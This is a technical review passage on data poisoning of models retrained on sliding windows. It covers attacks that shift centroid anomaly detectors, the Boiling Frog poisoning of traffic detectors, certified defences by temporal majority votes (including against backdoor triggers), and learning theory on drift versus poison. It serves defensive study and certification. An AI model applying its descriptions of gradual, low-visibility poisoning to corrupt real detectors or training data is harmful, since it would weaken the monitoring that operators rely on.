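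An attacker can also move the centre under nearest-out, although this looks like the hardest rule to attack because each new point replaces a similar one and should barely shift the centre. For each stored point, the attacker searches the region where that point is the nearest neighbour and finds the accepted location furthest ahead of it in the direction of A. The attacker then uses whichever region offers the largest gain. Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with w = 100 and 500 attack points, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, and found that displacement still grew linearly. In few dimensions the attack was about as slow as against unlimited memory, but in many dimensions it was faster than against average-out.

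A rough volume argument explains this. If w stored points divide the accepted region, of radius r, into equal balls, each ball has a radius of r/w^(1/d) in d dimensions. With w = 100, that is 0.1r in two dimensions and 0.95r in 100 dimensions. In many dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbour is almost r away, so replacing it moves the centre almost as much as replacing any other point.

### An attacker with a fixed share of the data

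So far no honest data have arrived during the attack. Now suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν and is otherwise an honest point, drawn from a distribution whose mean is c₀. For the moment, suppose also that the detector accepts every honest point, wherever the centre has moved. Under average-out, an attack point still moves the centre forward by 1/w radii. An honest point pulls it back by D/w on average, so the pull grows as the centre moves away. The expected change per arriving point is

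(1/w) × [ν − (1 − ν)D].

This is zero when

D = ν/(1 − ν).

If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the malicious points can push the centre outward on average only until its displacement reaches ν/(1 − ν) radii, beyond which the honest data pull it back. The average displacement therefore never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii for a share of 5%, 0.11 for 10% and 0.25 for 20%. To keep the centre 2 radii from its starting point, the attacker would have to supply two thirds of all data. On average, the attacker can get a malicious point accepted only if it lies within r/(1 − ν) of the original centre.

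The window length w has dropped out of the ceiling. It remains in the formula for the average displacement after i arriving points, honest ones included:

E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/w)ⁱ] × ν/(1 − ν).

With ν = 5%, the displacement reaches 95% of its ceiling after about 3.15w arrivals. That is 3,150 points for w = 1,000 and 315,000 for w = 100,000, but the ceiling is 0.053 in both cases.

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the one under unlimited memory, where the attacker needs exponentially more data to push the centre further. But the exponential result assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, a detector that never forgets has the same ceiling, because push and pull balance at the same point, but the displacement approaches it more slowly. With ν = 5% and 1,000 initial points, the displacement reaches 95% of the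 ceiling after about 22,400 arrivals without forgetting, compared with 3,150 with it. The ceiling is also the same under oldest-out. Once the displacement D is steady, a share ν of the window lies one radius ahead of the centre and the rest lies at 0 on average, so D = ν(D + 1), which again gives ν/(1 − ν).

Forgetting therefore lets an attacker mislead this detector faster, but no further in the end. It also lets the detector recover faster. Once the attack stops, honest points halve the displacement after about 0.7w arrivals under average-out, and on average remove it after w arrivals under oldest-out. A detector that never forgets has to double the number of points it holds to halve the displacement.

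Window length still matters for two reasons. The first is that the ceiling limits only the *average* displacement, whereas the attacker needs the centre to be close enough only once. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance, and this bound shrinks as w grows. For ν = 5%, it limits the long-run standard deviation to 0.024 radii with w = 1,000. With w = 100, the limit is 0.075 radii, which is more than the ceiling itself. With a very short window, the centre may therefore reach by chance a target that it would not reach on average.

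The derivation assumes that attack points are randomly mixed with honest ones, so it does not cover an attacker who saves them up and sends them together. Suppose 100,000 points arrive in a year and 5% of them are poisoned. Sending those 5,000 points consecutively moves an average-out centre by 5 radii when w = 1,000, almost a hundred times the ceiling, but by only 0.05 radii when w = 100,000. A defender who relies on the ceiling has to limit the attacker's share at all times, not just over the year. If that is impossible, a long window is much safer.

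### When the detector starts to reject honest points

The assumption that the detector accepts every honest point is unrealistic, because it filters honest data too. As the centre moves, honest points on the far side fall outside the accepted region and stop pulling the centre back, so the attack speeds up. If all honest points lie within one radius of c₀ and the centre has moved by more than two radii, the detector rejects every honest point and cannot recover even if the attacker leaves.

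Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms, which are honest points that the detector rejects. If their rate exceeds a limit α, the operator treats the attack as discovered and restores a safe earlier centre. On the further assumption that honest data are spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, the average displacement satisfies

E(Dᵢ) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

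With α = 0, the bound is again ν/(1 − ν). With ν = 5%, limiting false alarms to 0.5% raises the bound from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, and limiting them to 1% raises it to 0.063. Realistic limits therefore weaken the original guarantee only slightly.

The operator needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, and training on it only after checking the rate. In their experiments, they measured the rate on 500 requests known to be legitimate. A live system would need a comparable source of trusted data.

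### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of requests to web servers at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random as honest data. For malicious data, they used 69 attacks from 20 classes of exploit in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set the detector's radius so that it rejected 0.1% of honest requests.

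Kloft and Laskov first gave the attacker full control, against a nearest-out detector with w = 250. The attacker cannot always send the ideal point, because each point must come from a working request, and finding the request that best matches a given set of three-byte sequences is computationally intractable in general. They proposed stitching together pieces of real requests and hiding them in a part of the message that the server ignores. Their simulated attack advanced at about half the rate that theory gives for average-out, a difference they attribute to the attack's approximations. Even so, the attack got each of the 20 exploits accepted by overwriting between 2% and 35% of the stored points.

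The attack needed so few points because the exploits were close to normal traffic. Their typical distances outside the accepted region ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. Unlimited memory would have helped little at these distances. With w = 1,000, even the most distant exploit takes about 196 points against a detector that never forgets, compared with 179 under average-out.

A limit on the attacker's share made much more difference. Solving the ceiling for ν gives the smallest share with which an exploit at distance D can succeed on average:

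ν = D/(1 + D).

For the 20 classes, this critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. It was above 13% for fifteen classes and below 10% for the other five. An operator who wants protection from all 20 has to keep the attacker's share of traffic below 5.5%. Kloft and Laskov argue that generating such a share on a busy site could be prohibitively expensive. It would cost much less on a site with few visitors.

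They then simulated the attack on an average-out detector for the exploits at the two extremes:

| Exploit | Distance outside the accepted region | Critical share in theory | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV, the furthest | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
| ALT-N WebAdmin, the nearest | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

The theoretical values come from the simple ceiling, which assumes no false alarms. With the 0.5% false-alarm limit that Kloft and Laskov recommend for this detector, the proved thresholds fall slightly, to 14.8% and 5.0%, and the four outcomes fit these too. The agreement is impressive for a worst-case bound, although it rests on only two exploits. The honest requests came from a fixed pool, so the tests did not include the drift that a window is meant to handle.

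### Detectors that do not average

The ceiling depends heavily on how this detector learns. Its model is a mean and it rejects any point beyond the radius, so one new point can move the model only a short, known distance. A headline classifier has no fixed radius to limit the effect of a strange headline, and the proof doesn't cover how the classifier's parameters respond to one.

Other assumptions would be hard to meet even for a centroid detector. The centre must be clean when the attack starts, the radius must stay fixed, and the mean of the honest data must not move. If honest traffic drifts away from A, the centre lags behind it, and a longer window makes the lag worse. The proof does extend to kernels, which are functions that compare data points and allow the same detector to accept regions more complicated than a simple ball. With kernels, the bound may overestimate what an attacker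 can do, because the ideal attack point may not correspond to any real request.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a different kind of model trained on a filtered window. The model detects anomalies in traffic on backbone networks, the high-capacity links between cities. It uses principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the data vary most, treats variation along those directions as normal, and raises an alarm when the remaining variation is too large. The operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing any anomalies that the old detector found. The training data therefore form a one-week sliding window, and the filter carries information from each model to the next.

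The attacker wants to flood one route through the network later without setting off an alarm. The attacker first adds junk traffic to that route, mostly when it is already busy, so that traffic there varies more. The retrained detector then treats such variation as normal. Nelson reports that on traffic from Abilene, a backbone network in the United States, one week of junk that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%.

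Rubinstein and colleagues also designed a slower version of the attack, called Boiling Frog. The attacker starts with very little junk and adds more each week, so that each poisoned week looks normal to a detector trained on the week before. In Nelson's experiments, increases of 5% or 15% per week substantially raised the share of missed floods within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took many weeks but were harder to notice. As with the centroid, the attack's effect lasts after the model forgets the poisoned data, because training on each week's poison makes the detector more likely to accept the next week's.

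The defence that gives the study its name replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians, which a few extreme values barely affect. For a given amount of junk, it roughly halved the attacker's success rate, and it performed about as well as the original when nobody attacked. These results are experimental and provide no ceiling comparable to ν/(1 − ν). *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, examines the same weakness in industrial plants. There, neural-network detectors retrain on data from daily operation, and an attacker who controls some of the sensors can fake their readings.

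## How does a vote among models from different periods certify a prediction?

The filtered detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied could move without limit because each model helped determine the next model's training data. Training every model from scratch on unfiltered data removes this dependence, so the effects of poison end after w models. But on a news site, poison planted last month has already reached the model that labels today's headlines. Wang and Feizi's defence, *temporal aggregation*, keeps the models from earlier months and takes a majority vote among them and the newest one. Models that finished training before the attack began contain no poison, and if enough of them agree, they outvote the rest.

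### One new model per period, k votes per headline

Each model in the vote is a *base classifier*, or voter for short. The defender chooses the window length w, the number of voters k and a rule for ties. The procedure at the end of each period T is:

1. Train one new voter from scratch on the data of periods T − w + 1 to T.
2. Add it to the earlier voters and discard the oldest, so that the k latest remain.
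3. Label each input by running all k voters and returning the label with the most votes. If labels tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order, such as the alphabet.

Voter i is the model trained on periods i − w + 1 to i. At the end of period T, the voters are numbers T − k + 1 to T. The oldest voter's data start in period T − k − w + 2, so the vote depends on the last k + w − 1 periods. With monthly periods, k = 24 and w = 6, that is 29 months.

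Training takes no more compute than for a single sliding-window model, because the defender trains one model per period and reuses the rest. Prediction takes more, because k models have to process every input. The increase is small on the simulated news site, where the voters differ only in their final layer of 768 × 41, or about 31,500, weights. It is a serious obstacle for large models that share no weights. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies a vote of this general type to language models and names the delay in producing answers as an open problem.

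Temporal aggregation derives from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), which divides the training set among the voters by a fixed rule instead of by date. The proofs for both methods require deterministic training, but ordinary neural-network training starts from random parameters and reads the data in random order. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples before training and fix the random seed, the number that determines all later random choices. They use a different seed for each voter because this makes the voters' errors less alike and gave the best accuracy.

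On the news site, the number of the month could serve as the seed. A single random-number generator that kept running from month to month would not work, because one extra headline in March could use up an extra random number and slightly change every later model, even those trained only on clean data.

### Attacks that began recently

The first theorem concerns earliness, or how long ago the attack began. Let c be the label that the vote returns. Ignore the τ newest voters, and let V(a) be the number of votes for label a among the k − τ that remain. If

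V(c) ≥ V(a) + τ for every other label a,

then no attack of earliness τ or less can change the label that the vote returns. Where the tie rule prefers a to c, the inequality has to be strict.

Every sample that the attacker inserted or removed dates from period T − τ + 1 or later. Voters up to number T − τ were trained only on earlier periods, so the attack doesn't change their training data, and because training is deterministic, their votes stay the same too. Only the remaining τ voters, numbers T − τ + 1 to T, can change their votes. In the worst case, they all vote for the same rival a, which then has V(a) + τ votes, while c still has at least V(c).

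The window length w does not appear in this condition. It sets how far back each voter's training data go, but a recent attack can only reach voters whose data end after the attack began. Lengthening the window from one month to twelve therefore leaves the number of exposed voters at τ, though it does change what the voters learn and so how they vote.

To certify a headline, the defender removes the newest vote, then the two newest, and so on, until the condition fails. The last τ for which the condition held is the headline's certified earliness. Computing it requires no extra training or knowledge of the correct answer, so the site can do this for every incoming headline.

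### Attacks that were short

The second theorem covers attacks of limited duration that may have happened at any time. Suppose the poisoned samples all fall in periods s to s + τ − 1. Just as it would affect successive models, the attack exposes every voter from number s to number s + τ + w − 2, the last whose window still includes a poisoned period. That makes

τ + w − 1 consecutive voters.

The defender does not know s, so the recount has to succeed for every possible position of the attack. For each block of τ + w − 1 neighbouring voters, the defender ignores the votes in the block, counts the others and checks that

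V(c) ≥ V(a) + τ + w − 1 for every other label a,

again strictly where the tie rule prefers a. If every block passes, no attack of duration τ or less can change the label. An attack near either end of the look-back exposes fewer of the k voters, so the check on full blocks covers it too.

With k = 24 and w = 6, an attack lasting up to three months exposes at most eight of the voting models, and there are 17 blocks of eight consecutive models to check.

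### Five voters by hand

Suppose five voters, ordered from oldest to newest, give the labels A, A, A, B and A, and ties go to A. Without an attack, A wins by four votes to one. B is the strongest rival because it already has a vote.

| Attack | Votes it cannot reach | Worst result, A to B | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliness 2 | A, A, A | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| Earliness 3 | A, A | 2 to 3 | No |
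| Duration 1, w = 1, on any one voter for A | Three for A, one for B | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| Duration 1, w = 2, on the two oldest voters | A, B, A | 2 to 3 | No |

The certified earliness is 2 whether w is 1 or 2, because it depends only on the order of the votes. With w = 1, the certified duration is 1, because a one-period attack exposes only one voter, and A wins whichever voter that is. A duration of 2 can't be certified, because a two-period attack could expose the two oldest voters. With w = 2, no duration is certified, because even a one-period attack exposes two neighbouring voters.

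Both recounts use more information than the size of the majority. In the vote that Levine and Feizi analyse, an attacker can aim each poisoned sample at any voter they choose. Every voter that switches from A to B reduces A's lead by two, so A can safely lose half as many voters as its lead, rounded down. If A leads by four votes to one, it can lose one voter. In temporal aggregation, an attacker who started two periods ago can only reach the two newest voters, and here one of them already votes for B. Even if the attacker makes both vote for B, A's lead falls by two instead of four, and A still wins by three votes to two.

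### The best possible certificates

The largest certificates arise when all k voters agree. After an attack exposes m of them, the original label has k − m votes and the rival m, so the label survives if m ≤ k/2, provided it wins ties. An attack of earliness τ exposes τ voters, and one of duration τ up to τ + w − 1. This gives

certified earliness ≤ k/2

certified duration ≤ k/2 − w + 1

rounded down to whole periods. If k is even and the tie rule favours the rival, both limits fall by one. With 24 voters that each learn from w months, and ties in the label's favour, the limits are:

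| Window w | Months of data behind the vote | Largest certified earliness | Largest certified duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 29 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 35 | 12 months | 1 month |
| 13 months | 36 | 12 months | None |

Each month added to the window lowers the limit on duration by one month but does not change the limit on earliness. To guarantee robustness against six-month attacks, a defender needs at least 2(6 + w − 1) voters. That is 12 voters and 12 months of data if w = 1, but 22 voters and 27 months of data if w = 6.

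If an attacker can completely control every exposed model, no better counting rule could raise these limits for this vote. The theorems assume such control, so they allow unlimited poison within the permitted periods. But the recount also treats one planted headline the same as a million, although a single headline would probably not change most models' votes.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in a second paper from the same year, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that certificates from votes also cover backdoors. The defender recounts the votes on the headline as received, including the trigger phrase. If the headline has a certified earliness of six months, an attacker who began planting the trigger within the last six months has not changed its label, because models trained without the poison would have returned the same one.

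### A certified answer can be out of date

Like other certificates for single predictions, this one can protect a wrong answer. This matters in practice when the data drifts, because recent poison and real changes in the data both cause newer models to disagree with older ones, and the recount favors the older models.

In the example of the headline about a television star who runs for office, let k = 24 and w = 1, with ties resolved alphabetically. Suppose every voter trained before the campaign labels the headline "entertainment" and every voter trained since labels it "politics". Ten months into the campaign, "entertainment" still wins by 14 votes to 10. The 12 oldest voters all choose "entertainment", so even if the 12 newest all chose "politics", the vote would tie and "entertainment" would win alphabetically. The outdated answer therefore has a certified earliness of 12 months, the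 highest possible.

After 13 months "politics" wins by 13 to 11, but this correct answer has no certificate. Flipping one exposed voter would tie the vote at 12 to 12, and the tie would go to "entertainment". "Politics" would be certified for an earliness of six months only after 19 months. By then, ignoring the six newest voters leaves 13 votes for "politics", against five for "entertainment" plus the six that an attacker might control. Strong certificates require many voters, but adding voters makes a new answer take longer to win the vote and then to be certified.

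An outdated answer does not count toward Wang and Feizi's robust fraction, but the site cannot tell that the answer is wrong when a headline arrives, because it does not yet know the correct category.

### When the data may already contain poison

The proofs assumed clean data that an attacker then changes, but a site operator's stored data may already include an attack. The certificate still applies, because the difference between two datasets is the same in both directions. If the attacker inserted 40 headlines in November, the operator could restore the clean data by removing those 40. Both changes involve the same samples and dates, so they have the same earliness and duration. A certificate computed on the poisoned data therefore covers the clean data as one of the permitted alternatives, and the vote would have returned the same label without the attack. Ghitu and Wicker likewise stress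 that guarantees from votes do not assume a clean training set.

The guarantee is even stronger for earliness. The recount for earliness τ uses only the k − τ oldest voters, and an attack of earliness τ cannot affect any of them. Such an attacker can neither produce a false certificate nor remove a genuine one, no matter how many times the attack changes during those τ periods.

Certificates for duration lack this second property, so an attacker can make the operator less sure of the answers without changing any of them. Suppose five voters with w = 1 all vote for A, which certifies a duration of 2. An attacker active for one period changes the newest vote to B. The majority is still A, as guaranteed, but the certified duration drops to 1.

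These inferences hold only if the real attack is within the certified limit, and we can't tell from the votes whether it is. For example, if someone has controlled the site's incoming headlines for three years, all 24 voters might now label a story about a company's losses "good news". Because the voters agree, the recount would give the largest certified earliness that the vote allows. The certificate would be valid, since no attack that began within that time could have caused the answer, but the attack that did cause it began earlier.

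### An attacker who never stops

Temporal aggregation offers no time-based guarantee against an attacker who has been active throughout the look-back window. Every voting model has trained on at least one poisoned period, so no clean votes remain.

The attacker need not be active every month. With 24 voters and w = 6, each planted headline enters the training data of six successive voters, so four headlines planted six months apart can reach all 24. These headlines span 19 months, but the longest duration this vote can certify is seven. Four headlines out of tens of thousands are very unlikely to change the outcome, but a certificate based on time alone cannot rule it out. A budget for the number of poisoned samples handles this attacker better.

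A related result suggests that part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study a single model that learns from one dataset after another, with a penalty that keeps it close to its previous parameters. They ask whether its error approaches the lowest that any one model could achieve over all the datasets. If the attacker poisons a fixed fraction of the datasets and can shift their average, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees this. Hu and Duan argue that poison which shifts the data this often is statistically indistinguishable from genuine change, so any penalty strong enough to keep it out would also stop the model from learning.

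The guarantee holds again if the attacker poisons only a limited number of datasets, however severely, but the model then needs a test for suspicious updates. Hu and Duan combine the last two updates into a score that cancels out the effect of everything earlier, and reject updates with a high score. Size alone would be unreliable, because a large update may come from a poisoned dataset corrupting a good model or from a clean dataset correcting a model damaged by earlier poison. Temporal aggregation needs no such test, because its older models were not trained on the new data. Its guarantee also covers individual predictions, whereas Hu and Duan's covers only long-run error.

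### Extensions since 2023

As of December 2026, no work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to extend temporal aggregation or tighten its two theorems. Bose and colleagues call its setting the closest to their own, but their certificate bounds the average loss of a model that updates after every data point, and it involves no vote. Researchers have made more progress on votes where the attacker's budget is a number of samples, and some of their ideas would apply to temporal aggregation too.

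One way to tighten the certificate is to change how the votes are combined. Wang and Feizi point to Run-off Election, which sends the two labels with the most votes to a second round and gives tighter certificates for votes over partitions of the training set. A temporal vote could also have a second round, but this would need a new proof because an attacker could also influence which two labels reach that round.

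Another approach is to certify a weaker property. Ghitu and Wicker distinguish *stability*, meaning the attacker cannot change the output at all, from *validity*, meaning the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often much easier to guarantee. Suppose eight voters, from oldest to newest, label the story about the company's losses as business, money, business, money, business, money, business, business, with ties resolved alphabetically. The vote returns "business", but with a certified earliness of only 1. An attacker with two months could turn the two newest voters to "money", which would then win five to three.

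Two or three months are not enough for an attacker who specifically wants "good news". With three months, the three exposed voters choose "good news", but three of the five oldest choose "business", and the tie goes to "business", so the attacker needs a fourth month. The defender could therefore report an earliness of 3 instead of 1 for a targeted attack like this one. This calculation is simpler than Ghitu and Wicker's, which requires finding the set of voters the attacker can turn with the least effort, because the dates already determine which voters are exposed.

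The most promising improvement drops the assumption that any poisoned data gives the attacker control of a voter. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that calculates each voter's robustness instead, for an attacker who can change only training labels. For every voter and every rival label, the method computes the smallest number of changed labels that would switch the voter to that rival. It then finds the fewest changes in total that would alter the outcome of the vote. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ten voters certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median than 1,000 voters under the old assumption. The calculation is exact only for idealized neural networks of infinite width, and the method relies on looser bounds for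 ordinary networks.

This could especially improve certificates for duration in a temporal vote. With w = 6, a one-month attack affects the training data of six voters, but five sixths of each voter's data are clean. If changing a voter's prediction requires changing more labels than the month has headlines (about 2,700 on the news site), an attack confined to that month cannot change it, and the defender can count that vote as safe. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. It would not help against an attacker who can also add headlines, because enough new headlines in one month could outnumber those from the other five months.

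## What does the protection cost in accuracy on clean data?

A vote among monthly models can certify robustness to longer attacks when each model learns from fewer months, so a defender worried about poisoning prefers a short window. But a short window also gives each model less data to learn from, and how much this hurts accuracy on clean data depends mainly on drift.

### Too little data or too much old data

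Learning theorists studied this tradeoff in the 1990s for data that no attacker has poisoned but whose distribution changes slightly with each sample. They described the problem with two numbers. The *VC dimension*, d, measures how flexible a class of classification rules is. It is the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way, which is 769 for linear rules on 768 features. The drift rate, Δ, is the most that any rule's error rate can change from one sample to the next. In this theory, w counts samples, not months.

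A simple learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the last w samples. Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, bound how much worse this rule does on the next sample than the best rule in the class. Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence, the excess error is at most about

√(d/w) + Δw.

The term √(d/w) is the error from having too few samples, which can make a bad rule look good by chance. The term Δw is the error from old samples. A rule's error rate j steps ago can differ from its current error rate by up to jΔ, which averages to about Δw/2 over the window. Old samples can make the chosen rule look better than it is and the best rule look worse, so they can add up to twice that average, or about Δw, to the learner's error.

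The first term falls with w and the second rises, so the sum has a minimum. Setting its derivative to zero gives

Δ = √d / (2w^(3/2)), and therefore w = (√d / (2Δ))^(2/3).

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.001, that is (3.162/0.002)^(2/3), or about 136 samples.

| Window w | Too little data, √(d/w) | Old data, Δw | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 136 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
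| 272 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 544 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

A defender can make the window somewhat shorter, but not drastically shorter, than the length that minimizes the bound without raising the bound much. Halving that length raises the bound by only 11%, whatever d and Δ are, and also halves the number of successive models that a poisoned sample can affect. Cutting it to a quarter raises the bound by about 42%.

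At the best window, the bound is about 1.9 × (dΔ)^(1/3). More data cannot push the error below this, because the extra data would be too old. Mohri and Muñoz Medina credit the cube-root rate to earlier work by Philip Long. Barve and Long, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, express it as a limit on how fast the distribution can drift. A learner can stay within ε of the best rule if the drift is of order ε³/d, up to a logarithmic factor, and no learner can tolerate more than that order in general. Halving the acceptable error cuts the tolerable drift to an eighth.

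Learning is easier when some rule in the class always gives the right label, even though the correct rule changes over time. Helmbold and Long (1994) prove in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* that a learner can then tolerate drift of about ε²/d using only the most recent d/ε or so samples. The error from scarce data is only about d/w, because a bad rule soon mislabels a sample. Minimizing d/w + Δw gives w = √(d/Δ), or 100 samples in the example above, and a bound of 0.2 instead of 0.41.

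The choice of drift measure also matters. Earlier papers used the distance between whole distributions, which grows whenever the inputs change. Mohri and Muñoz Medina count only changes that affect some rule's error rate, and they construct a case where the older measure is near its maximum and theirs is zero. Many new names in a news site's headlines would not count as drift under their measure if every rule kept the same error rate.

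### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The formula for the best w requires Δ, which an operator rarely knows. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solves this with a search that starts from the latest sample and repeatedly doubles the window. Before going from r samples to 2r, the algorithm finds the rule whose measured error differs most between the two windows. It doubles the window if that difference is no larger than a threshold based on chance variation, which shrinks like 1/√r, and otherwise stops at r.

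The search does not estimate the drift, but its error is within a constant factor of the best bound available when the drift is known, apart from a very small logarithmic term. If there is no drift, it uses most of the data. The main practical obstacle is finding the rule with the largest difference, which is computationally hard for some classes.

Similar methods exist for related problems. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) adapts to drift rates that vary arbitrarily over time. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) estimates a changing set of proportions, such as the share of headlines in each category, and also tries increasingly large windows.

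Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee assumes honest samples, and the search gives an attacker a new target. Planting unusual samples among the newest r makes the two windows look different, which stops the search early and leaves the model with too little data. The stopping threshold is of order 1/√r, so on the order of √r planted samples are enough, regardless of the details of the attack.

### Adding poison to the formula

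Now suppose an attacker has altered m of the w samples in the window. This changes the measured error of every rule by at most m/w, so the bound becomes, again without constants,

√(d/w) + Δw + m/w.

This is a sketch that combines standard arguments, not a published theorem. It suggests that the defender has a reason to lengthen the window when the attacker controls a fixed *number* of samples, because honest data then dilute the poison. If the attacker instead controls a fixed *share* ν of the data, then m = νw, so the last term is the constant ν and the best window stays the same.

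| Poison in the window (d = 10, Δ = 0.001) | Best w | Bound at that w |
|---|---|---|
| None | 136 | 0.41 |
| 10 samples | 176 | 0.47 |
| 50 samples | 276 | 0.65 |
| 5% of samples | 136 | 0.46 |

Theorists have proved that, for streams without drift, more data cannot remove the effect of poisoning a fixed share of the samples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes the result for *malicious noise*, where an attacker replaces a share ν of the samples at will. Under a mild condition, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if ν exceeds 2ε/(1 + 2ε), however much data and computing time it has. Solving for ε gives a floor on the guaranteed error of ν/(2(1 − ν)), which is about 0.5% when the attacker replaces 1% of the samples and 5.6% when it replaces 10%.

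The term m/w describes average accuracy. An attacker who wants one particular prediction to fail can do far more harm by altering the same number of samples. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, 2025) prove that when no rule fits the honest data perfectly, the best achievable excess error against such an attacker is about √(dν), ignoring logarithmic factors. When some rule does fit perfectly, earlier work showed an error of order dν. Replacing ν with m/w suggests that one altered sample among 136 could add about √(10/136) = 0.27 to the error bound for a targeted headline, compared with 0.007 for the average one. The best window would then be about 215 samples instead of 136. Their theorem assumes that the data don't drift, so this too is only an extrapolation.

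The same paper notes that learners must use randomness to achieve the √(dν) rate, because small amounts of poison can force a deterministic learner to an error close to 1. The proofs for temporal aggregation require that the same data always produce the same model. An operator could meet this requirement by drawing a seed at random and then fixing it. The result of Chornomaz and colleagues holds even if the attacker can see the random bits, so fixing the seed, or even publishing it, would not lose the benefit of randomness that their theorem describes.

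A longer window dilutes a one-off attack but also keeps the poison for longer. Suppose an attacker plants 40 headlines on the simulated news site in one month. Those headlines make up about 1.5% of a one-month window and affect one model, or about 0.12% of a twelve-month window and affect twelve models. By the m/w sketch, the total harm over time is the same in both cases. For a targeted attack, where the harm grows with the square root of their share of the window, the total is about three and a half times as large with the longer window. The case for long windows is therefore weaker than the table suggests, at least if the attacker strikes once and the defender cares about every month equally.

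### When drift and poison arrive together

A defender might use a long window while the data are stable and drop the old data after a sudden change. This requires a detector that can distinguish real changes from poison. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study how well any detector can notice a single jump in the mean of the honest data when up to a share ν of each incoming sample's distribution is arbitrary.

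If the jump is smaller than roughly the contaminated share ν, no detector can find it reliably, because poison could have produced the same data. For data with tails like those of a normal distribution, the threshold is of order ν√log(1/ν), which is about 0.02 standard deviations for ν = 1%. If the defender can assume only that the variance is bounded, the threshold rises to order √ν, or about 0.1 standard deviations. The detector also needs enough data from before the jump. For moderate jumps above the threshold, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the jump's size, so a jump half as large takes about four times as long to find. During the delay, the model keeps learning from outdated data.

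*When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (Ardic and Koyuncu, 2026) shows the downside of caution in a simulated network of radio receivers. Each receiver learns the normal background power and raises an alarm when an unauthorized transmitter appears. The background drifts, so the receivers have to keep learning, with a memory of about 67 samples. When the transmitter stayed on for 800 samples, a receiver that learned from every sample came to treat it as background and stopped raising the alarm after about 150 samples.

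A *gate*, which stops the receiver from learning while recent readings look abnormal, kept the alarm on. But the background continued to drift, so by the end of the transmission the receiver's estimate was 0.79 decibels too low, and it needed another 306 samples to recover. Ardic and Koyuncu then let the receiver extrapolate the earlier drift while the gate was closed. This cut the error to 0.36 decibels and the recovery to 50 samples, but made a slow attack more effective. When the transmitter raised its power gradually, to 1.8 decibels over 1,200 samples, the gates never closed. The extrapolating receiver absorbed the whole increase and overshot to 2.01 decibels, while the ordinary gated receiver reached 1.73.

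A gate can have little effect on clean data. One that judged each reading separately rejected only 1.7% of clean readings, and it helped against an attacker who scattered 100 contaminated samples in short bursts. A gate that averaged over about ten samples admitted 99.6% of those contaminated samples when they arrived singly, but only 8.6% when they arrived in one burst. With both gates, absorbed contamination caused less than about 0.04 decibels of error, although the background estimate lagged slightly during long bursts.

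Corrupted labels can also force a trade-off between accuracy and computing time. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) study drifting linear rules when each label may flip at random, with a probability that varies between inputs but stays below a limit under one half. With unlimited computing time, the excess error still scales with Δ^(1/2), as it does without noise. Their fast algorithm's error exceeds the noise limit by an amount that scales with Δ^(1/3), and they give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can do better. At Δ = 0.001, Δ^(1/2) is about 0.03 and Δ^(1/3) is 0.1.

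The fast algorithm divides the stream into blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) samples, ignoring logarithms, and trains a new rule on each block from the same fixed starting point. A poisoned sample can therefore affect only one rule, which happens to help a defender. However, Ma and colleagues do not claim robustness to poisoning, and their guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses exactly which labels to flip.

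### What the headline benchmark measured

Wang and Feizi's simulated news site is the main test of how much temporal aggregation reduces accuracy on real data. The 91,329 test headlines date from February 2015 to December 2017. The 36 months of data before that are enough for 24 voters with twelve-month windows, which need 35 months. Wang and Feizi compared 20 combinations of w and k.

They also measured how the window length affects a single model when nobody attacks:

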